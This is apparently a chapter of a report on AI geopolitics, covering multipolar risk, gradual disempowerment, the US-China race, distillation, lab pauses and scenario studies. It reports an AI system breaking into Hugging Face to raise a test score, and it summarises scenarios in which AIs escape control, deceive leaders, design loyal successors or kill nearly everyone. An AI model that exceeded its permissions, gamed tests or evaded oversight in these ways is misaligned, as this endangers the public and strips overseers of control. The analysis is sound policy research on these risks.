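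Having many systems helps if one aligned system can protect everyone from the others, but is harmful if one misaligned system can destroy everyone regardless of what the others do. The table gives the chance that humanity survives.

| Chance that each system is aligned | One system | Ten systems, if one aligned system can protect everyone | Ten systems, if one misaligned system can destroy everyone |
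|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |

The truth may be somewhere in between, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's idea of a critical mass, where humanity survives if enough systems are aligned. If there are ten systems, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance of survival is 65% if one aligned system is enough to protect humanity, 26% if it takes two, and 7% if it takes three. That last figure is worse than the 10% chance from relying on a single system. Adding more systems makes the outcome more certain, but not necessarily better. With 1,000 independent systems, the aligned share would almost certainly be close to 10%, so humanity would almost certainly survive if a 5% share was enough, and almost certainly not if it took 15%.

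These figures also hold only if the systems succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely. Developers use similar training methods and much of the same data, and they copy one another's techniques. If there is a 50% chance that these shared methods determine the result for all ten systems at once, the chance that at least one is aligned falls from 65% to 38%. If they always do, that chance falls to 10%, the same as for a single system.

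Shared methods also reduce the chance that at least one system is misaligned. If each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, that chance falls from 65% to 38%, and then to 10%, as the systems share more of their methods. So when a leader's technology spreads by copying or theft, the number of powers grows, but the number of independent attempts at alignment may not. However, ten governments with copies of the same obedient model could still make ten separate decisions about whether to misuse it.

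Whether an aligned system could protect anyone depends partly on timing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model an AI that tries to disable all its rivals as soon as it can. Its attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. Suppose the second AI is about 60 days behind, an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defence takes about 3. The first AI will almost certainly win. If the lag is about 15 days, an attack takes about 30 and a defence still takes about 3, the first AI has only about a 0.3% chance. An aligned AI that arrives second can therefore help only if it is close behind or attacks are slow to prepare.

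Research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides have few resources. If each side finds one flaw in a large computer network, the flaws will probably differ, and the attacker can use the one that the defender missed. A defender with enough resources could find and fix nearly all the flaws, which gives some hope that well-funded, aligned AIs could protect computer networks. Protecting people may be harder, because an AI could survive an attack on its own data centres and still be unable to save billions of people from an engineered virus.

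### What competition does over time

Bostrom observes that when many actors can each take a step independently, the chance that at least one takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. The risk also accumulates over time. If each of ten powers had a 1% chance every year of releasing an AI that destroys civilisation, the chance of disaster over ten years would be about 63%, compared with about 10% for one power with the same annual risk. If rivals watched one another so closely that each power's annual risk fell to 0.1%, ten powers would be about as safe as one power with a 1% risk. The case for many powers therefore depends on rivalry making each of them much more careful, but most game-theory models of the race suggest that it makes them less careful.

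Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see long wars between AIs as the main danger of a multipolar world. Humanity could be a civilian casualty of such a war even if many of the AIs were on its side. They acknowledge that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single superintelligence.

Peaceful competition could also harm people. An AI that uses some of its resources to help people may lose ground to one that uses them all to grow. Even if most AIs started out aligned, the ones that gained the most power might be those that cared least about people.

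People could lose control without any AI rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI could slowly weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, people lose their bargaining power.

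Competition makes it hard to keep people in charge of decisions that AI makes faster and more cheaply. A company that does so may lose customers, and a state may fall behind its rivals. Even if each AI followed its instructions perfectly, the company or government giving them could become less and less responsive to what most people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system would not be enough to prevent this.

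David Duvenaud, a co-author, uses the history of democracy to explain why the change could be so large. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that democracy spread because states competed, and those that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. If AI did the producing and the fighting, a state could compete without treating its citizens well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, credits Kulveit and colleagues with a similar point about culture. Until now, a culture could last only if it kept people alive and productive, but it would no longer need to once AI made human work unnecessary.

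The process could begin before AI fully replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, suggests that human workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the assistants distort their users' view of reality or lead them to act against their own values, the teams' work may reflect human values less well, but the teams could still win business because they are faster or more capable.

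*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A war, a chip shortage or a public backlash could halt it. This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. But an interruption would help only if people used the time to change the incentives. Otherwise, the same competition would resume along with AI progress.

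Whether a single power would solve this problem depends on who controlled it. It could keep people in important jobs even if that made the economy less efficient, because no rival would take advantage. But it would need its citizens' work no more than competing states would, and it would lack the rivals that once gave rulers a reason to treat citizens well.

### Who the single power is

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what should follow if the first AGI project might become the de facto world government. It assumes that the developers can make AGI do what they want. They then have to decide what principles it will follow, and who has the last word when those principles are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice for the last word is the project's own governing board. If an intelligence explosion then put the project far ahead of everyone else, the board would decide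 what happened to the world, and it would give power back only if it chose to.

| Who runs the project | What could stop it from ruling the world | Who might rule if nothing did |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Its own government, which has more force, can watch the company and can take it over | The chief executive or the largest shareholders |
| One government | Other states, which can threaten war or withhold parts for making chips | That government, or a leader who takes it over |
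| A coalition of governments | Less than for one government, since it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain | Its members, who can oppose one another |

Forethought prefers a government to a company because corporate boards were not designed to hold political power. Once a company had AGI, its chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Forethought also expects that if a company got close to AGI, its government would step in anyway, but in a hurry and without allies.

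It prefers a coalition of governments to a single government because the other members could oppose any one that became authoritarian. But the rest of the world would find a coalition harder to stop. Someone who was sure that a single power was coming would therefore have a good reason to choose the coalition, but anyone who still hoped to avoid a single power might not want to build a project so well placed to become one.

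Forethought would limit membership to democracies. It doubts that the United States would give up enough power to join a democratic project open to all countries, and fears that pushing for one could lead the United States to go ahead alone. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from having a large electorate, even if it doesn't include the whole world. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world increases it only about tenfold.

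This arithmetic measures how many different views are represented, but a vote also protects the person who has it. The last tenfold increase would give a vote to most of the people alive, whose interests the coalition could otherwise ignore. Forethought replies in part that neither a coalition nor a world democracy would represent most of the beings affected, because most of them would live in the future or be animals or digital minds. That is a reason to represent those beings too, but only a weak reason to leave out billions of living people.

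Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Even 31% is a lot of support for authoritarian rule. A world government might also last much longer than people's current opinions, and a country that is democratic when it joins may not stay democratic.

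The voting rules have a similar problem with time. Forethought wants to fix each country's share of the votes, because a country could otherwise seize power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. It also wants larger countries to have more votes, because with one vote per country, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. But Forethought concedes that fixed shares become unfair as populations change. If two countries start with equal populations and equal votes, and one grows tenfold, each of its citizens ends up with a tenth of the voting power of a citizen of the other.

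Forethought proposes to deal with such difficulties by making the first arrangement temporary. The members would agree to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and AGI could help them design something better. Intelsat is not a very reassuring precedent, because its members operated in a world with courts, rival states and other ways to communicate, whereas nobody outside a world government could make its members keep their promise to renegotiate.

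Countries left out of the coalition might also steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack before the coalition became dominant, as Forethought acknowledges. It therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. China and Russia would have reason to doubt such assurances, since the coalition could break its promises once it could overrule everyone. Limiting the coalition to democracies could thus make the world after AGI freer but also raise the risk of war before then. Forethought says it holds its proposals weakly, and argues only that the prospect of a world government makes them more attractive, not that they are the best choice overall.

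Votes would also mean little if the country housing the data centres could ignore them. The members could spread the chips among several countries, or build the AI so that it ran only with several governments' permission, much as Bostrom suggests for surveillance. Either measure would make it harder for one member to use the AI against the rest. But if every member had a veto, any one of them could keep the coalition from stopping a dangerous project elsewhere.

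## What the present race shows

The kind of coalition Forethought proposes does not exist. The most advanced AI comes from a few private American companies, and Chinese and European companies are some months behind. The present race is the only part of the forecast that researchers can observe directly, by measuring these gaps and watching what the competitors do. But today's systems may be much weaker than the ones that would decide who holds power.

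### How far behind China is

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, which beat new models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse in a test of hacking skills published a week later by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into a way to run any code on the target computer, while Kimi K3 failed with all 41.

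The size of the American lead therefore depends on which skill is tested. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Their lag matters for misuse as well as for the race, because it shows roughly how soon people no company can cut off will have access to a dangerous skill. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

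Others have also measured the open-weight lag. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes the UK institute's tests of two Chinese models on cybersecurity tasks. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that the engineer Sebastian Raschka has tracked open-weight models since 2024 and looks up when a closed model first matched each one.

| Models | Lag | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
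| Best Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Two open-weight models, cybersecurity only, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Clark |
| Open-weight models at release, 2024 to 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 months | HeadTopics |

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The UK institute found that the open-weight lag in cybersecurity had shrunk from its 2025 level of six to ten months. CAISI's results suggest that the overall gap between the two countries is widening, but The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that an independent index shows it roughly constant, and suspects CAISI of a political agenda. In late 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that the lag could reach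 nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag between Chinese and US models. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched a Claude model that had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the same comparison gave 93 days, because the measured lag grows by a day every day until the next release. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare trend lines, which avoids this problem but can hide a sudden change.

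### Why the scores mislead

Gaps in scores are even harder to interpret than gaps in months. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. Tom's Hardware later reported that, on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, which is 28% lower.

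China appeared to lose a quarter of its ability in a few weeks because Artificial Analysis had changed its index, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse. Raschka uses a fixed early version, on which the same two models score 368 and 337, a difference of 8%. A percentage gap depends on which tests the index includes and how it converts the results into points, so it is a poor measure of how much more one model can do than another.

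Test scores can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that many companies buy training data for the tests they are behind on. It judges that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is probably narrower than the leading American models.

The largest omission is unreleased models. Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would make it about nine months. This is one analyst's guess, and nobody outside the companies can check it. Released models are the right ones to compare when assessing misuse by the public, but unreleased models matter more for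 who will reach AGI first or whose AI might escape first.

### Computing power, money and Europe

China is much further behind the United States in resources than in results. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a ratio of about 16 to one. ChinaTalk uses the same figure for the top companies in each country, including computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The two ratios differ partly because they cover different years and sets of chips.

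The gap in money is larger still. Stanford's index put private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out government funding, so they somewhat exaggerate the difference. Chinese companies also earn less, partly because they give their best models away. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading ones together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

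Europe is a weaker contender than its models suggest. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European companies six to 12 months behind the frontier, not far from China's position. But Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and attracts a small share of the investment. Negele and colleagues warn that Europe may have to choose between depending on foreign AI and becoming marginal. Segal thinks middle powers such as the EU, India and Japan would never catch up if AI began to improve itself and still needed huge amounts of energy, chips and capital.

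The number of contenders also depends on whether one counts countries or companies. On the Artificial Analysis index, four American companies rank ahead of every Chinese one, with Anthropic above OpenAI, Google and Meta. A single company could therefore win only by also beating its American rivals, or merging with them.

The American government does not clearly control these companies. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal concludes that the United States has not settled whether firms or the state should govern AI, but has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China. Models that treat each country as one player therefore fit China better than the United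 States.

### How followers keep up

A lead of seven months looks small if American companies have 16 times as much computing power. ChinaTalk explains this with a calculation by the think tank IFP. IFP estimates that this advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead, based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The estimate for distillation is rough because the evidence is scarce.

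ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind resistance. Chinese companies can buy training data months later at a much lower price, or read about techniques that have already worked. Spies can steal research secrets or the models themselves. ChinaTalk estimates that without all this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind.

Followers do not always need a model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, although little about it was public.

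American companies are trying to make copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who are extracting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Anthropic still expects attackers to find ways around its defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

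Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding skills. When a model works as a programmer, the customer has to see the code and many of the steps it takes. A follower can collect these, run the code to see what works, and train on the results. Chinese companies appear to have copied most in coding, where they are also closest to the United States. In February, Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges by Chinese companies seeking to copy its models. About 13 million came from MiniMax, which concentrated on coding. In September, Anthropic disclosed 151 million exchanges by Alibaba.

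Restricting chips is the other way to slow followers down. China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence but nothing more advanced, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese customers. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had reportedly already postponed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. But China has ordered few H200s. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was trying to build its own chips instead, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

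Chip controls hold back a whole industry more than they hold back its best model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares chips to factory equipment. A company short of chips can still put most of those it has into one large training run, but it will have fewer left for experiments and for serving customers. A single strong Chinese model is therefore poor evidence that the controls have failed. Anthropic argues that closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the company would benefit commercially from both.

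Copying can keep a follower close behind the leader but can't put it ahead. This is consistent with the record since 2023, as China has never led Epoch AI's index or fallen more than 14 months behind. Copying also makes China's position depend partly on American companies continuing to sell access to their best models, which a company close to AGI might stop doing.

### Whether AI progress is feeding on itself

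The economic models suggest that a lasting lead is most likely if AI does the research that improves AI. Anthropic has warned that AI could begin to improve itself sooner than most institutions are prepared for, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. AI research is mostly software work, so a model that can program for long periods without help could do much of it.

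The lag could stay at seven months in the early stages of an intelligence explosion, as it could without one, because the lag in months stays constant in Davidson's growth equation. A rise in progress per month would be a better sign of an explosion, especially inside the companies, which are the first to use the strongest models.

If progress became ten times as fast, China's seven-month lag would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. A close race today is therefore weak evidence that several powers would still be close after an intelligence explosion.

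On the other hand, coding is both the most useful skill for automating AI research and the one that Chinese companies have copied most successfully. If automation depends mainly on good programming, Chinese companies may be able to automate their research soon after American companies do. They would still have far fewer chips for running the automated researchers and their experiments.

Even a large lead in AI would not by itself give a state power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, argues that a state with AGI would have to find valuable tasks that it could do more cheaply than the alternatives. It might gain economic growth, influence over information, or new weapons, but each of these could be harder to achieve than it looks. The present race shows who has the best models but gives almost no evidence of who would be best at using them.

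### Whether China is racing to AGI

CNAS considers four interpretations of China's aims and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and CNAS thinks it may never do so.

Other accounts differ on how much each part of this mixture matters. Kyle Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI, not to achieve AGI. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, the most influential view in China may be that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. A government that held this view would care more about spreading AI through factories and hospitals than about building the strongest model.

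*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) finds that China supports AI in robots and drones partly as a path to AGI. Some Chinese researchers doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think machines must learn by acting in the physical world. If they are right, counting language models and chips could miss the Chinese effort that matters most. Spending on robots to reach AGI would also be hard to tell apart from ordinary industrial policy.

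Translation adds to the confusion. The newsletter High Capacity notes that local governments in China use a term for AGI that reads more like "general AI", and apply it to ordinary support for computing and applications. But the heads of Chinese AI companies often say openly that they are pursuing AGI.

Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but their government is mainly trying to put AI to use, so China as a whole does not clearly meet Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing. This could change quickly. The government has good reason to emphasise applications while it has few advanced chips, but it might pursue AGI if it had more chips or if there were an American breakthrough.

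Some critics think American companies promoted the idea of a race because it helped them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation would let Chinese companies get ahead. The heads of Palantir and Scale AI called for more military spending on AI to counter China, and their companies won large defence contracts. Soon after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* called for a huge build-out of computing power to beat China, he started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

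These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims about China, but they do not make the claims false. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has supported RAND and other organisations that appear to have shaped American policy on the race. Even if China is not rushing to AGI, American officials who speed up because they think it is may convince Chinese officials that they must hurry too.

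### What companies do when they see danger

By the end of July 2026, an AI system had broken into the AI company Hugging Face without human direction to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman, who had been a leading advocate of faster progress, later said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

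Anthropic had also temporarily changed its pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify rather than one-off decisions. He also thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents and should use the extra time to build them.

So companies do sometimes slow down without a law or a treaty. In the simplest game models, no competitor has a reason to do this alone. But a short pause does a company little harm, and the danger in this case was easy to see. It would be harder to see in a model that was hiding its aims. A company might also be less willing to pause if a rival were only weeks from AGI.

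Many people inside the companies want something more binding. Employees of several AI companies, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders, signed a letter about "pacing the frontier". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. The letter called for an international effort, but the paper suggests that starting with regulation inside the United States may be good. Anthropic has proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control. It said that all the leading companies would have to take part and show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the proposal is sincere and thinks that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep going at full speed.

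Amodei has said that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks that in practice the answer is always "larger". People who accept that Chinese models are behind still worry that China has an advantage in something else, such as talent, electricity or data.

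Qian argues that these worries are mostly exaggerated. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses most of it, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. Chinese and American companies also train their models on much the same internet text.

A government that always finds a new reason to feel threatened might keep racing no matter how far ahead it is. That possibility weakens the hope, which Armstrong and colleagues' model supports, that a large lead would make the leader careful.

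A slowdown might reduce the lead by less than Amodei's rule implies. If 16 times as much computing power adds 13 months to the lead, and each doubling adds the same amount, then American companies could give up half of their computing power and lose only a little over three months. ChinaTalk also considers what would happen if companies kept new models private for an extra six months while testing them. Chinese companies would then have to wait about six months longer for new models to copy, so the gap might hardly change.

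Keeping a model private does not slow AI progress. It gives the public less opportunity to misuse the model, but the model could still escape, and only a few insiders would have access to it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments began to talk more seriously about AI in May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing. China then confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue, as SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Bessent said that they would also set up a protocol to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. The protocol resembles the cooperation on nonproliferation in Root's last game, but it is difficult to reconcile with the release of open-weight models, which nonstate actors can download.

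When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Urgent* (2026), the account from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed the dialogue and the channel but called the technology AI throughout.

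The channel could reduce the risk of war on the way to AGI, because a government that could ask about an alarming event would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A government that had lost control of an AI might keep quiet, especially if admitting it would show how advanced its AI was.

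The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Rendall and colleagues recommend a similar sharing of safety methods. Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

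That understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice. A person might then approve every operation without really deciding anything. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

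The reported agreements cover communication, testing and the use of weapons, but none limits how capable an AI either country may build. Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. The Commerce Department announced its latest chip restrictions days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

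## Written scenarios and crisis exercises

No agreement between the United States and China prevents either from building AGI, so the race could still end in many ways. Researchers explore these outcomes by writing scenarios, which are stories about how events might unfold, and by running exercises in which people act out a crisis. These methods can raise possibilities that equations leave out, such as a government having to respond to an attack without knowing who launched it, but they can't show how likely those possibilities are.

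### How researchers make scenarios

Some teams build scenarios almost mechanically. For the five scenarios in *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that were fairly independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research, or whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all others.

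Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers, and grouped the rest by similarity. The published collection has five scenarios with two endings each.

The Centre for Future Generations says in an account of its method that it left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist but do not lead to large-scale misuse. It excluded this combination because worlds with misuse matter more for policy, "not because it is unlikely". Ruling out that pair of answers removes a quarter of the 512 possible sets, so counting the remaining scenarios would exaggerate how often open-weight models lead to large-scale misuse.

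The team also ruled out worlds without a treaty that have a clear front-runner but an American lead over China of less than a year. These two answers conflict if the front-runner is American, but by the team's definitions both would also be true if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else, so the rule excludes that possibility too.

Added detail makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones happen, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. Even experts overlook this. In a 1983 study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second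 group gave the higher figure, although both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

The economist Thomas Schelling warned that planners tend to treat unfamiliar events as improbable and so never think about them seriously. A scenario makes such an event familiar enough to discuss. It can also state what would have to be true for the event to happen, so that people can track whether those assumptions hold. The usual advice drawn from scenarios is to prepare for many futures. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, concludes that governments must prepare for the full range of them, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

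### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind eight scenarios in a RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They chose the scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and revised them after interviewing 26 experts. They asked the experts which of several early versions was most likely, but published no tally of the answers. They acknowledge that most of the interviewees were AI experts, whose blind spots may have carried over into the scenarios.

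The eight scenarios differ in how centralised the development of AGI is and whom it favours.

| Who gains power | Several developers race closely | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

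The scenarios Cold War 2 and The Wild Frontier differ in the cost of AGI. In Cold War 2, AGI is so expensive that only the United States and China can keep up. Their systems end up roughly equal, and their rivalry leaves little room to cooperate on safety. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap, or theft and open release spread it everywhere. Companies, criminals and political radicals all have it, and the least cautious developers go on to train superintelligence.

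The two scenarios in which the United States gains differ in how much AI helps attack relative to defence. In one, AI helps both about equally, so American companies and their allies can deploy AGI widely, which helps society defend itself. In the other, The New '90s, AI is much better at finding flaws in software than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development and decides who gets access. Other countries fall more than a year behind.

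In the scenario Authoritarian Advantage, China gains power because it uses AGI more effectively than democracies do. It sells surveillance systems abroad and replaces low-skilled workers with robots, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. AGI also gives Chinese leaders honest advice, which dictators rarely get from frightened subordinates. This benefit depends on the AI being loyal and truthful, because a misaligned AI that a dictator trusted above everyone else would be well placed to deceive him.

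Two scenarios describe how AGI might be stopped. In The Corked Bottle, an accident, such as an AI failure that damages critical infrastructure, leads to a treaty with international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China sign it but secretly keep working on powerful AI at a slower pace. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears it is about to fall permanently behind and takes drastic action, perhaps by trying to seize Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor.

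In The AGI Coup, a few companies rush out AI systems that coordinate with one another and pursue their own aims. People come to depend on these systems so heavily that they can't turn them off, even after noticing that something is wrong.

The table's columns describe how AGI is developed, not who can overrule whom afterwards, so the table does not show that half of these futures are multipolar. The democratic coalition starts with developers in several countries and ends with a widening American lead. In the AGI Coup, there are several companies at the start, but one coalition of AIs ends up in charge. Mushroom Cloud Computing is a catastrophe on the way to AGI, so it belongs in the separate term for disasters before power has settled. Only Cold War 2, The Wild Frontier and The Corked Bottle clearly leave several powers in place.

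### Superpowers, middle powers and two endings

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper from Conjecture, assumes that countries fail to set up any system that could prevent dangerous AI, and concentrates on cases where AI automates AI research. Superpowers then race to superintelligence, and the paper finds three possible outcomes: one superpower dominates the world permanently, a superpower that is losing starts a war to stop the leader, or people lose control of the AI.

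These outcomes do not include a lasting balance between superpowers because the team expects whoever has the best AI for research to improve fastest in every field that matters. This resembles running Sytsma's economic model only with values that make a technology lead self-reinforcing. The team does not claim that its conclusions hold if AI progress levels off first. For that case, it makes no forecast and only lists risks, including mass manipulation and weaker AI that still undermines nuclear deterrence.

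Middle powers have little influence in the Conjecture model. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them, but only until the superpower built its own supply chain, which the team expects to take a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear threat is hard to use against AI research because the line a rival must not cross is vague and the punishment cannot start small.

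A middle power might therefore ally itself with one superpower, a strategy the team calls the Vassal's Wager. For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war, and then respect the sovereignty of a country that can no longer resist it. Even if each of these four conditions had an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the wager would have only a 41% chance of success.

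Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its research while China steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest AI is misaligned, and a small committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using it.

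In one ending, the committee carries on because it fears losing to China. The AI designs its successor to be loyal to it, gains control of the economy and the military, and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee restricts the AI, brings in outside researchers and builds safer systems whose reasoning people can read. Meanwhile, the United States pools its companies' computing power to stay ahead. People keep control, but the committee that commands the superintelligence has enormous power over everyone else.

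In both endings, the United States and China make a deal, but their superintelligences negotiate it, and a misaligned AI bargains for itself. A formal agreement between the two governments would therefore be poor evidence that the governments still held power, even though the world might look multipolar to someone reading the news.

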